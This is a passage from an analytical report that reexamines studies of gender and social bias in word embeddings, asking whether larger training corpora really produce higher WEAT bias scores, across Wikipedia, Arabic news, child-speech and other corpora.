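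Lauscher and Glavaš report no similarity benchmark for any of the languages. The best substitute is an experiment by Grave and colleagues, who trained an improved version of fastText on Wikipedia alone and then on Wikipedia plus a web crawl, and tested both on analogies. For German, Spanish and Italian, the extra text made almost no difference. For Finnish, whose Wikipedia has 127 million tokens, accuracy rose from 46.8 to 70.3 percent. The Turkish and Croatian Wikipedias are smaller still, so their vectors could probably have been improved a lot too.

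The career and family test seems to contradict this, since Croatian (1.83) and Turkish (1.85) match English (1.83). These scores are close to the maximum of 2, where noise has less effect, but that isn't enough to explain them. If the English scores are free of noise, then by the formula in the previous section, noise that lowered the instruments score from the English 1.55 to the Turkish 0.83 would also lower the career score from 1.83 to about 1.29. If noise is the explanation, it must have affected the instruments test much more than the career test.

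That is plausible, because names such as *John* and words such as *children* are much more common than *harpsichord*. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020) measured how well vectors trained on growing samples of Spanish text could be matched with their English translations. Results for frequent words levelled off at 1 to 2 million sentences, but those for rarer words kept improving until about 10 million. If its sentences are as long on average as those in Svoboda and Beliga's full corpus, the Croatian Wikipedia has roughly 4 million, enough for the frequent words but not for the rarer ones.

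The career test is also weak evidence of Croatian or Turkish stereotypes, because Lauscher and Glavaš left the English first names untranslated. Most people called *John* or *Lisa* in a Turkish encyclopedia are presumably foreigners.

### Which word lists cause the low scores

A further experiment by Lauscher and Glavaš helps to locate the problem. They rotated the vectors of one language so that common words landed as close as possible to their translations in another. Rotation leaves the cosines within each language unchanged, but makes it possible to test, say, Croatian instruments and weapons with English pleasant and unpleasant words. They used this to study how biases carry over between languages. The same results show whether a low score comes from the target words or the attribute words:

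| Test | Both lists in the language | Its target words, English attribute words | English target words, its attribute words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruments and weapons, Croatian | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.60 |
| Instruments and weapons, Turkish | 0.83 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| Maths and arts, German | 0.46 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| Maths and arts, Croatian | 0.72 | 1.46 | 0.26 |
| Maths and arts, Turkish | −0.88 | 1.22 | 0.49 |
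| Illness and duration, Croatian | −0.40 | 1.54 | −0.59 |

In Croatian, the weak point of the instruments test is the instrument and weapon names, as expected if a small corpus gives poor vectors for rare nouns. In Turkish, the pleasant and unpleasant words seem to be the bigger problem. Across the six partner languages, Turkish instruments and weapons average 1.36 with foreign pleasant and unpleasant words, but foreign instruments and weapons average only 1.05 with Turkish pleasant and unpleasant words. Words like *love* and *murder* are not rare, so the translations may contribute to the problem as well as the corpus.

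*ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages* (Toney-Wails and Caliskan, 2020) provides some independent evidence for this. It compared how pleasant a few hundred words appear in fastText vectors with how pleasant people rate them. The correlation was 0.87 for English, 0.80 for German and 0.73 for Turkish, the lowest of seven languages, even though these vectors were trained on a web crawl as well as Wikipedia.

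For maths and arts, the problem is the male and female terms. German, Croatian and Turkish maths and arts words all give clear scores with English gender words. English maths and arts words give low scores with German, Croatian or Turkish gender words, although the English text contains the stereotype. This happens with the large German Wikipedia as much as with the two small ones, so corpus size can't be the main reason. The pattern also weakens the conclusion that German texts are less biased. However, the high scores in the middle column don't prove the opposite, because the rotation puts the German word for algebra close to *algebra*, so the German words partly take on the associations of the English ones.

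The Croatian illness score appears to be an artefact of the word list. Croatian duration words give negative scores with every other language's illness words, from −0.59 to −1.80, while Croatian illness words give positive scores with every other language's duration words. The most likely cause is a mistranslated or ambiguous word. Without the illness test, Croatian has a higher average bias than German and Turkish, and the correlation between size and average bias drops from 0.61 to 0.39.

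### What varies along with size

**Grammatical gender.** Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) studied Spanish and French fastText vectors in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*. They found a cosine of 0.39 between the direction that separates masculine from feminine nouns and the one that separates men from women. A feminine noun can therefore lie closer to words for women because of grammar alone. The German words for algebra, geometry, equation, number and addition are all feminine, while *Tanz* (dance) and *Roman* (novel) are masculine, which would lower the German maths score. Grammar can't explain everything, since the Spanish words for algebra, geometry and equation are also feminine, yet Spanish scores 1.47. In Polish, Toney-Wails and Caliskan found a reversed science stereotype and traced it to a word list in which most of the science words were feminine. When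 they removed the grammatical direction from the vectors, the result moved back towards the usual stereotype.

Turkish, by contrast, has no grammatical gender, and its pronouns don't distinguish *he* from *she*, so two of the most useful English gender words have no separate translations. This may be one reason Turkish has the lowest score of all the languages for maths (−0.88) and the highest for science (1.72).

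*Global Voices, Local Biases* reports that human translations of the word lists almost always give larger effect sizes than machine translations. Even lists checked by native speakers contain errors. In Toney-Wails and Caliskan's Chinese list, the weapon *club* became the word for a social club, and in their Polish list the insect *fly* became the verb.

In a highly inflected language, words have more forms, so the same amount of text contains fewer examples of each form on average. *Word and Phrase Translation with word2vec* (2017) reports 254 tokens per distinct word form in the English Wikipedia, 216 in the Spanish and only 85 in the German. Rare compounds must account for much of the low German figure, so common words may not be affected. But Svoboda and Beliga found lower benchmark scores for Croatian even with 1.37 billion tokens from the Croatian Wikipedia and other text. Skip-gram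 scored 0.52 on a translated WordSim353, against 0.65 for English vectors trained on 2.2 billion tokens. They attribute the gap to inflection and free word order, though the Croatian benchmark reused the English ratings, which may also have lowered the score.

Svoboda and Beliga's fastText skip-gram vectors solved 48 percent of analogies about Croatian cities and regions, but only 4 percent of those about American cities and states. Wikipedias differ in what they cover, and words from a thinly covered subject will have poor vectors even if the whole corpus is large.

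Toney-Wails and Caliskan ran the science and arts test in seven languages, and the scores had a variance of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for flowers and insects and 0.09 for instruments and weapons. Small corpora can't be the main cause, because the web crawl alone supplied more than 20 billion tokens for at least five of those languages. The science scores in Lauscher and Glavaš's Wikipedia vectors have almost the same variance, 0.47. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in what people in different countries write about women and science, but grammar and translation also contribute.

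A comparison within one language would avoid most of these problems. In *subs2vec*, Van Paridon and Thompson (2020) trained fastText vectors on film and television subtitles and on Wikipedia. The subtitle corpus was six times as large as Wikipedia for Croatian and four times as large for Turkish. Running the same translated tests on both sets of vectors would keep the language and word lists constant, but the text type would still differ. The follow-up study in Arabic also controlled for text type by using news corpora of two sizes.

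### Web pages, encyclopedia articles and tweets

Lauscher and Glavaš compared GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, Common Crawl and tweets, all in English, so translation does not affect the comparison. The effect sizes across all ten tests average 1.37 for Wikipedia, 1.46 for Common Crawl and 0.88 for tweets. The tweet vectors scored lower than the Wikipedia vectors on every test.

Lauscher and Glavaš do not give the sizes of the three corpora, but they probably used the ready-made vectors from Stanford NLP. Stanford's tweet corpus has 27 billion tokens, its Wikipedia corpus has 6 billion, including a collection of news, and its two web crawls have 42 billion and 840 billion. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, give the same figures for the tweets and the crawls. If these were the vectors, the tweet corpus was more than four times as large as the Wikipedia corpus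 but produced weaker associations, so size alone doesn't determine the score. The web crawl was at least seven times as large as the Wikipedia corpus, but its average was only 0.09 higher. This is consistent with scores levelling off once the vectors are good, though the type of text also differed.

Poor vectors don't obviously explain the tweet results either. The low score on instruments and weapons suggested that the tweet vectors were weak. But when Toney-Wails and Caliskan compared Stanford's tweet vectors with human pleasantness ratings for about 400 words, the correlation was at least 0.82, in the same range as for six other English embeddings, so the vectors for ordinary pleasant and unpleasant words must be reasonably good. Words such as *bassoon* and *harpoon* may still be too rare on Twitter to have good vectors, or people there may use words like *club* and *horn* in other senses.

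The algorithm can matter more than any of this. On English Wikipedia, Lauscher and Glavaš's three tests of European American and African American names gave scores between 1.16 and 1.40 with GloVe, but between −0.09 and −0.36 with fastText and CBOW. They suggest that fastText resists bias because it also learns from the characters in a word, but CBOW doesn't use characters and its scores were just as low. If the GloVe vectors were Stanford's, which were also trained on news text, that text may partly explain the difference, since it would have supplied many more examples of people's names.

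## Arabic news at two corpus sizes: the direct test

In their 2020 study of Arabic, Lauscher and colleagues trained vectors on news corpora of two sizes from the same years, and measured the vectors' quality and bias. The language, word lists, algorithm and type of text stay the same, so the comparison avoids most of the problems with the seven Wikipedias.

The text comes from the Leipzig Corpora Collection, a public archive of corpora in many languages, each containing 10,000 to 1 million randomly selected sentences. Lauscher and colleagues trained 300-dimensional CBOW vectors on Arabic news corpora of 300,000 and 1 million sentences, each from a single year between 2007 and 2017. Both sizes are small. If the sentences average 20 to 25 words, the smaller corpora have about 7 million tokens and the larger ones about 22 million, a quarter of the size of the Croatian Wikipedia. A word that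 occurs once per million tokens would then appear about 7 times in a smaller corpus and 22 times in a larger one.

Two random samples of the same year's news should contain stereotyped and neutral sentences in about the same proportions, whatever their size. So if the larger sample consistently gives a higher bias score, the likely reason is that the algorithm learns more from additional examples.

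Lauscher and colleagues measured bias with the WEAT, using maths and arts words with male and female terms. They translated the English lists with Google Translate, and a native speaker checked and corrected the translations. They measured vector quality on the Arabic sentence pairs from SemEval-2017. They also ran a clustering test, in which the k-means++ algorithm sorts the maths and arts words into two groups using only their vectors. The score is the share of words that land in the right group, averaged over 20 runs. It is 1 if the two lists separate perfectly and about 0.5 if they are fully mixed. Lauscher and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of implicit bias.

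| Year | Maths, arts: 300,000 sentences | Maths, arts: 1 million | Benchmark: 300,000 | Benchmark: 1 million | Clustering: 300,000 | Clustering: 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | −0.35 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 2008 | −0.33 | – | 0.38 | – | 0.76 | – |
| 2009 | −0.52 | 0.92* | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 2010 | −0.45 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
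| 2011 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 2015 | −0.02 | 0.97* | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 2016 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 2017 | 0.16 | 0.95* | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Mean | −0.14 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

An asterisk marks a significant bias score. There are results for only seven larger corpora. The first is from 2007 or 2008, more likely 2007, because Lauscher and colleagues describe a trend in the larger corpora that begins that year. The choice makes almost no difference to the averages.

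### Two readings of the same scores

None of the smaller corpora gives a significant score, but three of the larger ones do. Lauscher and colleagues first say that this agrees with the earlier conjecture that larger corpora bring out more bias. They then suggest that it could reflect the quality of the vectors, since those from the smaller corpora have lower benchmark scores. In their conclusion, they give only the first explanation and list it as confirmed that embeddings from larger corpora have more prominent biases. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), who study bias in news articles, take the measurement problem more seriously. They name a shortage of training text and differences in word frequency among the problems that can make WEAT inaccurate.

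The number of significant years is a poor summary of the results. With eight words in each list, a score has to reach about 0.85 to be significant, so 0.92 in 2009 counts as bias and 0.72 in 2016 does not. If every year's news had the same association, with an effect size of 0.64, such a test would detect it about 37 percent of the time, or in two or three years out of seven. Three significant years is therefore about what one would expect if the years did not really differ.

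In all seven years with both sizes, the larger corpus has the higher bias score, by 0.75 on average. If corpus size made no difference, all seven pairs would differ in the same direction only one time in 64. The larger corpus also has the higher benchmark score in every year, by 0.05 on average. Adding text therefore does raise the bias score, but because quality rises with size, the yearly comparison alone can't show which of the two is responsible.

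### How much of the difference the benchmark explains

Lauscher and colleagues did not analyse how the benchmark relates to the bias scores. The calculations here are this report's own, based on their published figures.

Across all 15 embeddings, the benchmark and the bias score have a correlation of 0.66. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between the two corpus sizes, so it supports the quality explanation less than it appears to. The larger corpora have higher scores on both measures, which would produce a correlation even if vector quality had no effect on bias. Within the larger corpora the correlation is only 0.07, and within the smaller ones it is 0.34. The vectors with the highest benchmark score, 0.44, had a bias score of just 0.08.

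These low correlations are only weak evidence against the quality explanation. With seven embeddings, a correlation of 0.07 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. The benchmark scores also vary little within each size, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for the smaller corpora and 0.03 for the larger ones, while the standard error of a single score is about 0.05. All the embeddings are scored on the same pairs, so some of that error cancels out in comparisons, but much of the remaining variation could still be chance. Each embedding also comes from a different year, so real changes in what newspapers wrote would weaken the correlation too.

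Within the two groups, an improvement of 0.05 on the benchmark goes with an increase of about 0.13 in the bias score. By this estimate, the benchmark accounts for about a sixth of the 0.78 gap between the groups' averages. The estimate is very uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from no contribution to about 70 percent of the gap. Errors in the benchmark scores also tend to make the estimate too low.

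Another approach is to compare only embeddings with the same benchmark score. Six embeddings score 0.37 or 0.38:

| Benchmark | 300,000 sentences | 1 million sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.38 | −0.35, −0.33, −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Mean bias score | −0.10 | 0.41 |

The larger corpora still have higher bias scores, by about 0.5, which favours the size explanation. But this compares two embeddings with four, and none of the six scores is significant. The two larger corpora have the two highest bias scores, which would happen by chance one time in 15.

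The matching is also a problem, because it compares the two embeddings with the lowest benchmark scores in the larger-corpus group with the four that have the highest scores in the smaller-corpus group. Those scores are probably due partly to luck, so the larger-corpus embeddings are likely to be somewhat better than their scores indicate and the smaller-corpus ones somewhat worse. The six embeddings may therefore not be equally good.

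A sentence benchmark is also a rather indirect measure of the vectors used in the bias test. Averaging all the words in a sentence cancels out much of the error in any one vector, and most of the words are common. The bias test depends on 16 target words, some of which, such as *algebra* and *symphony*, are presumably rare in the news. Two embeddings could have the same benchmark score even if one had much better vectors for those words.

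### Why the small corpora have negative scores

Independent noise moves effect sizes towards zero on average but doesn't normally push them below it, yet the smaller corpora from 2007 to 2010 all have scores between −0.52 and −0.33. Noise alone would also usually spread the scores more widely, since noise-only scores have a standard deviation of 0.52.

The scores from the smaller corpora rise over the decade, too. They average −0.41 for the first four years and 0.13 for the last four, and their correlation with the year is 0.84, which is significant for eight points. The scores from the larger corpora also rise, but their correlation of 0.70 is just short of significance. The benchmark scores of the smaller corpora hardly change over time, so better vectors don't explain the rise. Arabic news may have become more stereotyped, or the mix of newspapers in the collection may have changed. In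 either case, 300,000 sentences were enough to detect the trend, although the scores were about 0.75 lower than those from a million sentences.

Grammatical gender may explain this consistent difference, since it could affect many of the words in the same direction. Lauscher and colleagues included both masculine and feminine forms of words for people, such as *engineer*, but a word like *algebra* has only one gender. In their Arabic lists, the words for maths, geometry, equations, addition and numbers are feminine or take feminine agreement, compared with only three of the eight arts words (*novel*, *symphony* and *drama*). Grammar would therefore pull the maths words towards the female terms and lower the score, much as it may do in German. If CBOW needs less text to learn grammatical patterns than to learn the association between maths and men, vectors trained on the small corpora would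 mainly reflect grammar. This is speculative, but one could check it by balancing the lists for grammatical gender and training the vectors again.

Several of the words also have other meanings that are more common in the news. The Arabic word for computation, *hisab*, also means an account, such as a bank account. The word for calculus, *tahlil*, is the ordinary word for analysis, and the word for addition occurs in the phrase for "in addition to". Among the arts words, *riwaya* can mean a novel or someone's version of events. Men appear more often than women in political and business news, so a word like *analysis* could be closer to the male terms without any stereotype about mathematics. With the larger corpora, the test would then detect a real association, but not the one it is supposed to measure.

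### All the years together

Lauscher and colleagues also combined the yearly corpora of 1 million sentences into a single corpus, which would contain about 7 million sentences, and trained new vectors on it. They compared its scores with the averages of the yearly embeddings, this time for four bias tests:

| Measure | WEAT: yearly average | WEAT: combined corpus | Clustering: yearly average | Clustering: combined corpus |
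| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers, insects | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Instruments, weapons | 1.03 | 1.28 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Maths, arts | 0.69 | 0.56 (ns) | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Science, arts | −0.47 | −0.73 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The benchmark score rose from 0.41 to 0.52, more than twice the improvement from 300,000 to 1 million sentences, but the maths and arts score fell from 0.69 to a non-significant 0.56. The seven yearly scores average 0.64, so the published 0.69 may be an error and the true fall only 0.08. Either fall is small compared with the variation between years, so the combined corpus is not clearly less biased, but there is no sign that bias increased.

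This is a serious problem for the claim that more text means more bias. If bias grew with corpus size, seven times as much text should have raised the score again. The science and arts score, already negative, moved further from the usual stereotype. Only the instruments and weapons score rose, and that test does not involve people. The average of all four scores fell from 0.48 to 0.44.

The combined corpus also shows that the correlation of 0.66 between benchmark and bias is unreliable. If that relation had held, an improvement of 0.11 on the benchmark would have raised the maths and arts score by about 1.1. A roughly level score is consistent with the quality explanation if the underlying association is moderate and the yearly vectors were already good enough to show most of it. But that explanation also predicts an increase for flowers and insects, where the score barely changed.

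Lauscher and colleagues instead conclude from this experiment that one can roughly predict the biases of a large corpus by averaging those of its parts. They report a correlation of 0.66 between the yearly averages and the combined results, across all four tests and both the WEAT and clustering scores. (The match with the other 0.66 is a coincidence.) They seem to have ignored the minus signs on the science scores, because the correlation is 0.97 when the signs are included. That figure is no more reliable, since it depends heavily on the science test alone. In any case, if the bias of the whole is about the average of its parts, combining the parts has not increased it. This fits poorly with their other conclusion, that larger corpora lead to more prominent biases.

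### Ready-made Arabic vectors

The yearly comparison uses one gender test and one algorithm. Lauscher and colleagues also tested six ready-made embeddings, which give some idea of how widely the result applies. Two are fastText embeddings trained on Wikipedia and web pages, one in Modern Standard Arabic and one in Egyptian Arabic. The other four are from AraVec, a collection of Arabic word2vec embeddings. All have 300 numbers per word.

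| Vectors | Flowers, insects | Instruments, weapons | Maths, arts | Science, arts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fastText, Modern Standard Arabic | 0.85 | 0.51 (ns) | −0.15 (ns) | 0.05 (ns) |
| fastText, Egyptian Arabic | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.65 (ns) | 0.09 (ns) |
| AraVec skip-gram, Wikipedia | 0.27 (ns) | 0.98 | 0.22 (ns) | 0.13 (ns) |
| AraVec skip-gram, Twitter | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.38 (ns) | −0.98 (ns) |
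| AraVec CBOW, Wikipedia | 0.43 (ns) | 1.21 | 0.57 (ns) | −0.38 (ns) |
| AraVec CBOW, Twitter | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.41 (ns) | −0.49 (ns) |

Nine of the twelve non-social scores are significant, but none of the twelve gender scores is. The non-social tests have an advantage because their English originals use 25 words per list instead of eight. Even so, the gender scores are low, and a third are negative. The three significant years in the news corpora therefore look more like an exception than the norm for Arabic.

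Lauscher and colleagues conclude from the fastText results that Egyptian Arabic text is more biased than text in the standard language. But the Egyptian vectors have higher scores on all four tests, including the two harmless ones, so something other than stereotypes may have raised them. Neither embedding has a benchmark score that could help check this. The Egyptian corpus was presumably much smaller, since far less is written in the dialect. If so, the larger corpus again did not produce higher bias scores.

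The AraVec results also show how much a score can change when the text stays the same. Lauscher and colleagues compared skip-gram vectors from Wikipedia with 100 and 300 numbers per word. The maths and arts score fell from 0.66 to 0.13 with the longer vectors, although they had expected more bias. In a version that treats some phrases as single words, it fell from 0.54 to 0.22. Across the four tests and two versions, seven of the eight scores were closer to zero with the longer vectors. None of the gender scores was significant, so Lauscher and colleagues saw no notable effect except on instruments and weapons. But the first drop in the maths and arts score is more than two thirds of the average difference between the two sizes of news corpus. Scores would also be expected to fall if longer vectors are noisier, in which case 300 numbers per word may have been too many for 300,000 sentences.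 Retraining on the smaller news corpora with 100 numbers per word would be an easy check.

Other bias measures are inconclusive. The Embedding Coherence Test averages the maths vectors and the arts vectors separately, then checks whether the two averages rank the gender terms in the same order of closeness. A correlation of 1 between the rankings means no difference, and lower values mean more bias. For the AraVec skip-gram vectors from Wikipedia, the correlation was −0.6, a strong and significant difference, although their WEAT score was only 0.22. Both results can be correct, because the coherence test does not distinguish between male and female terms and would also detect, for example, a difference between formal and informal words. A test based on analogies gave scores between 0.31 and 0.57 for maths and arts, where about 0.5 would mean no preference. It found no preference for flowers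 and insects either, with scores between 0.39 and 0.50, so it may be insensitive.

### The clustering test

The clustering scores average 0.69 for the smaller corpora and 0.64 for the larger ones, whereas the larger corpora should score higher if more text brought out more implicit bias. The smaller corpus has the higher score in four of the seven years with both sizes. The highest score, 0.80, comes from the smaller 2016 corpus, whose vectors have a WEAT score of only 0.30.

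The two tests can disagree because the clustering test uses no gender words. Gonen and Goldberg proposed it in 2019 to check whether methods for removing bias had only hidden the bias. It suits words that should differ only in their gender associations. Maths and arts words also differ in meaning, so good vectors should separate them even if the text treats men and women identically. Flowers and insects separate much more clearly in the yearly news embeddings, with an average of 0.91, and that separation isn't evidence of social bias.

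The clustering score isn't a dependable measure of vector quality either. It correlates strongly with the benchmark among the smaller corpora (0.89) but only weakly among the larger ones (0.15). Flowers and insects also separate less well in the combined corpus, which has the best vectors, than in the yearly corpora.

This also affects the study's best-known result, that implicit gender bias in Arabic news rose steadily between 2007 and 2017. In the larger corpora, the clustering score rose from 0.53 to 0.72. In the smaller corpora, it was 0.75 in both 2007 and 2017 and fell to 0.50 in between. Since both sets are random samples of news from the same years, a steady change in the text should appear in both. Even if the rise in the larger corpora is real, it shows that the vectors for maths and arts words moved further apart, which could happen without any change in how newspapers wrote about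 men and women.

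## Small corpora that show clear stereotypes

Lauscher and colleagues found no significant gender bias in any year in Arabic news corpora of roughly 7 million tokens. But some English corpora of that size or smaller show clear gender stereotypes, and some much larger ones show hardly any.

### Speech, books, film and television

Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, studied whether children hear and use the same gender stereotypes as adults. They assembled seven English corpora of speech, books, films and television programmes, totalling 65 million words. The speech by and to children comes from recorded conversations between parents and children, who were about three on average. The adult speech comes from telephone calls in 1990 and 1991, the books mostly date from before 1923, and volunteers transcribed the films and television programmes.

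They trained separate fastText vectors on each corpus and ran four WEATs. The target words were 13 female terms (such as *she*, *mommy* and *grandma*) and 13 male ones. A positive score means that, compared with the male terms, the female terms lie closer to good than bad, home than work, arts than science, or reading than maths.

| Corpus | Words (millions) | Good, bad | Home, work | Arts, science | Reading, maths | Average |
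| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film and television for adults | 2.1 | 0.36 | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Speech by children | 2.6 | 0.96* | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.61* |
| Speech by adults | 3.1 | 0.46 | 1.07* | 0.91* | 1.62* | 1.02* |
| Books for children | 4.6 | 0.77 | 1.05* | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.76* |
| Speech to children | 5.8 | 0.79 | −0.13 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.44* |
| Film and television for children | 6.7 | −0.19 | 0.97* | −0.44 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
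| Books for adults | 40.3 | 0.63 | 1.09* | 0.90* | 0.17 | 0.67* |

Asterisks mark p-values below 0.05. The average score is positive in all seven corpora and significant in five. The second-largest corpus has the lowest average, the smallest has the second-lowest, and the highest comes from only 3.1 million words of telephone calls. The rank correlation between corpus size and average score is −0.04.

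Within a single format, larger corpora don't show stronger stereotypes either. The books for adults have almost nine times as many words as the books for children, and a slightly lower average. The largest speech corpus and the larger film and television corpus also have the lowest averages for their format. These differences are small compared with their standard errors of about 0.2, and chance alone would fairly often produce as much variation as there is among the seven averages (p = 0.14). Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that film and television score low because they are more recent, but the effect of date can't be separated from that of format, because the books are all old and the films and programmes are mostly newer.

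Only 8 of the 28 individual scores are significant, which is weak evidence about the corpora. With 13 words per list, random divisions of the words give effect sizes with a standard deviation of about 0.40, so a score must reach roughly 0.8 in magnitude to be significant in a two-sided test. The published standard errors lie between 0.38 and 0.46 for corpora of every size, so the 40-million-word corpus had no advantage in reaching significance.

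Averaging the four tests gives more statistical power, but the meta-analysis treats them as independent even though they all use the same 26 gender words. An error in the vector for *she* would affect all four, so the p-values for the averages are probably too small.

### Were the vectors good enough?

Charlesworth and colleagues report no similarity benchmark, but they checked the vectors in other ways. They first tested whether words in the same list, such as the words for home, were closer to one another than to words in other lists. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 66 of 70 cases and just short of significant in the other four.

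They also ran the non-social test of instruments and weapons, and the scores were between 1.32 and 1.50 in all seven corpora. Caliskan and colleagues got 1.53 from 840 billion tokens. Under the noise formula given earlier, noise that lowered this score from 1.53 to 1.32 would lower a gender score of 1.06 to about 0.84. That much noise could not explain the difference between the gender scores of 1.02 for telephone calls and 0.27 for children's film and television.

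The gender scores were also broadly similar when they retrained the vectors with GloVe, and when they ran the tests on vectors from a web crawl of more than 600 billion words, about 15,000 times as many as in the biggest of the seven corpora. The crawl should have given much higher scores if size alone determined the amount of stereotype.

Job titles give the best evidence for the quality of the vectors because they concern gender directly. Averaged over the corpora, a title's closeness to male terms correlated at 0.53 with the share of men in that job in 1998. For the 2.6 million words spoken by children, the correlation was 0.46 across 28 jobs. Single words were less reliable. For example, *sheriff* was among the jobs most associated with women in the children's speech, along with *nurse*, *maid* and *teacher*.

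The choice of test words is probably a large part of why a few million words were enough here, when about 7 million were not in Arabic. Charlesworth and colleagues used only attribute and gender words that occur in the children's speech. Their maths list contains *count*, *number* and *puzzle* instead of the usual *algebra* and *calculus*. They also reduced every word to its root form, so that *running* and *ran* both counted as examples of *run*. Both choices give the algorithm more examples of each test word. fastText also works better with little text than the CBOW algorithm used for Arabic, and English nouns have no grammatical gender to interfere.

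The small corpora were much less useful for rarer words. Of 306 job titles, only 82 appeared in any of the seven corpora and only 17 appeared in all of them. Studying stereotypes about geologists or upholsterers would require more text, even if the conversations were highly stereotyped.

### Stereotypes in simple counts

Apsel and Jones (2025), in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, used a web corpus of similar size. It was a sample of C4, a cleaned version of the Common Crawl, and had 67.2 million tokens after they removed very common words and punctuation. Its text type is closer to that of Caliskan and colleagues' web crawl, which was about 12,500 times as large.

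Apsel and Jones ran all ten of Caliskan and colleagues' tests without training vectors, replacing the cosine with two measures based on counts. The first, PPMI, measured direct association. The second measured indirect association, or how much two words' strongest neighbours overlap.

| Test | Direct association | Indirect association |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers, insects | 1.02* | 1.39* |
| Instruments, weapons | 1.37* | 1.31* |
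| Names, career and family | 1.67* | 1.40* |
| Maths, arts | 1.20* | 0.45 |
| Science, arts | 1.33* | 0.25 |

Direct association was significant in nine of the ten tests, including all three on gender, so the stereotypes are already present in the counts from 67 million tokens. Indirect association was significant in only five tests, and not for maths or science.

Embeddings give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours, so a corpus could contain a direct link between maths and men that shows up only weakly in its vectors. But Apsel and Jones did not repeat the analysis on a larger sample, so it remains unclear whether more text would strengthen the indirect associations for maths and science.

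### A century of growing text

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, compared embeddings that other researchers had trained separately for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, using American English texts and Google Books. The amount of text generally increased over the century, so stereotypes should be stronger in later decades if larger corpora strengthen them.

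For gender, Garg and colleagues averaged the vectors of 20 male words and of 20 female words, then compared each occupation's distance from the two averages. Occupations were closer to the male average in every decade, but the gap narrowed steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s, while women's share of those jobs rose. The bias fell as the corpora grew, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger corpora simply produced more bias.

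Changing vector quality might still have distorted the trend. Garg and colleagues check for this with two graphs in an appendix to the 2017 preprint of their paper. One shows that the words in each group list occur more often in later decades. The other shows the variance of the vectors within each list, averaged over the dimensions. For every group except Russian surnames, it stays roughly level, with perhaps a slight fall as the corpora grow. They conclude that the quality of the group averages hardly changes and cannot explain the trends.

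What the variance measures is easier to see because they scaled every vector to length 1. Added up over all dimensions, the variance within a list is then

$$\text{total variance} = 1 - \|\bar{v}\|^2$$

where the last term is the squared length of the list's average vector. That squared length equals the average cosine between all pairs of words in the list, counting each word's cosine with itself. Two vectors at right angles have a total variance of 0.5, and two identical vectors have none. A level variance therefore means that words such as *he*, *father* and *uncle* stayed about as similar to one another over the century. Severe noise in the early decades would have made them less similar and raised the variance.

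As a check on the trends, this is too weak to support the conclusion by itself:

- It covers the group words, which include some of the most common words in English, and averaging 20 of them cancels much of the remaining noise. It does not cover the occupations, such as *auctioneer* and *statistician*, whose vectors are more likely to be poor.
- The variance combines noise with real differences in meaning. If the words in a list drifted apart in meaning while their vectors improved, the two changes could cancel out.
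- It can't detect a shift that moves all the words in a list together. Rising word counts might cause one, since *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings* (2023) reports that gender scores depend on how frequent a word is.

The direction of the trend is a better argument for their conclusion. Random noise in vectors of length 1 tends to shrink the differences between cosines, so poor early vectors should have made the early bias look smaller than it was. Correcting for that would make the decline steeper. Stereotypes also changed in different ways. Words for intelligence moved towards women, especially after the 1960s, while words for physical appearance showed no significant trend. A general improvement in the vectors would not obviously produce that pattern.

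The comparison with census data offers some further support. In every decade, an occupation's bias score was significantly related to the share of women who worked in it. In the preprint, the score explained between 27 and 30 percent of the variation in the first three decades, but only 11 to 18 percent in the last three. If the early vectors had been much worse, one would expect the relation to be weaker in the early decades. However, the variance in the census figures between occupations fell by about two thirds from the 1910s to the 1990s, and this alone would weaken the later relation.

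The evidence is weaker for ethnic stereotypes, which Garg and colleagues measured with surnames. Surnames are rarer than words like *he* and *she*, and Vallebueno and colleagues found no significant trend for Asian surnames.

### News, tweets, medical papers and a very small corpus

In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, Chaloner and Maldonado (2019) ran five tests for gender bias on vectors from four kinds of text. The news vectors come from about 100 billion words of Google News, and the Twitter vectors from 400 million tweets. The medical vectors come from PubMed, a large collection of biomedical papers and abstracts. They have two versions: one uses the 2 nearest words on each side as context, and the other uses the nearest 30.

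The fourth source, GAP, is a small set of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. Chaloner and Maldonado trained fastText vectors on GAP themselves but used ready-made skip-gram vectors for the other sources. They give vocabulary sizes instead of token counts.

| Text | Distinct words | Career, family | Maths, arts | Science, arts | Intelligence, appearance | Strength, weakness | Average |
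| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google News | 3 million | 1.37* | 1.02* | 1.25* | 0.98* | 0.89* | 1.10 |
| Twitter | 3 million | 1.31* | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
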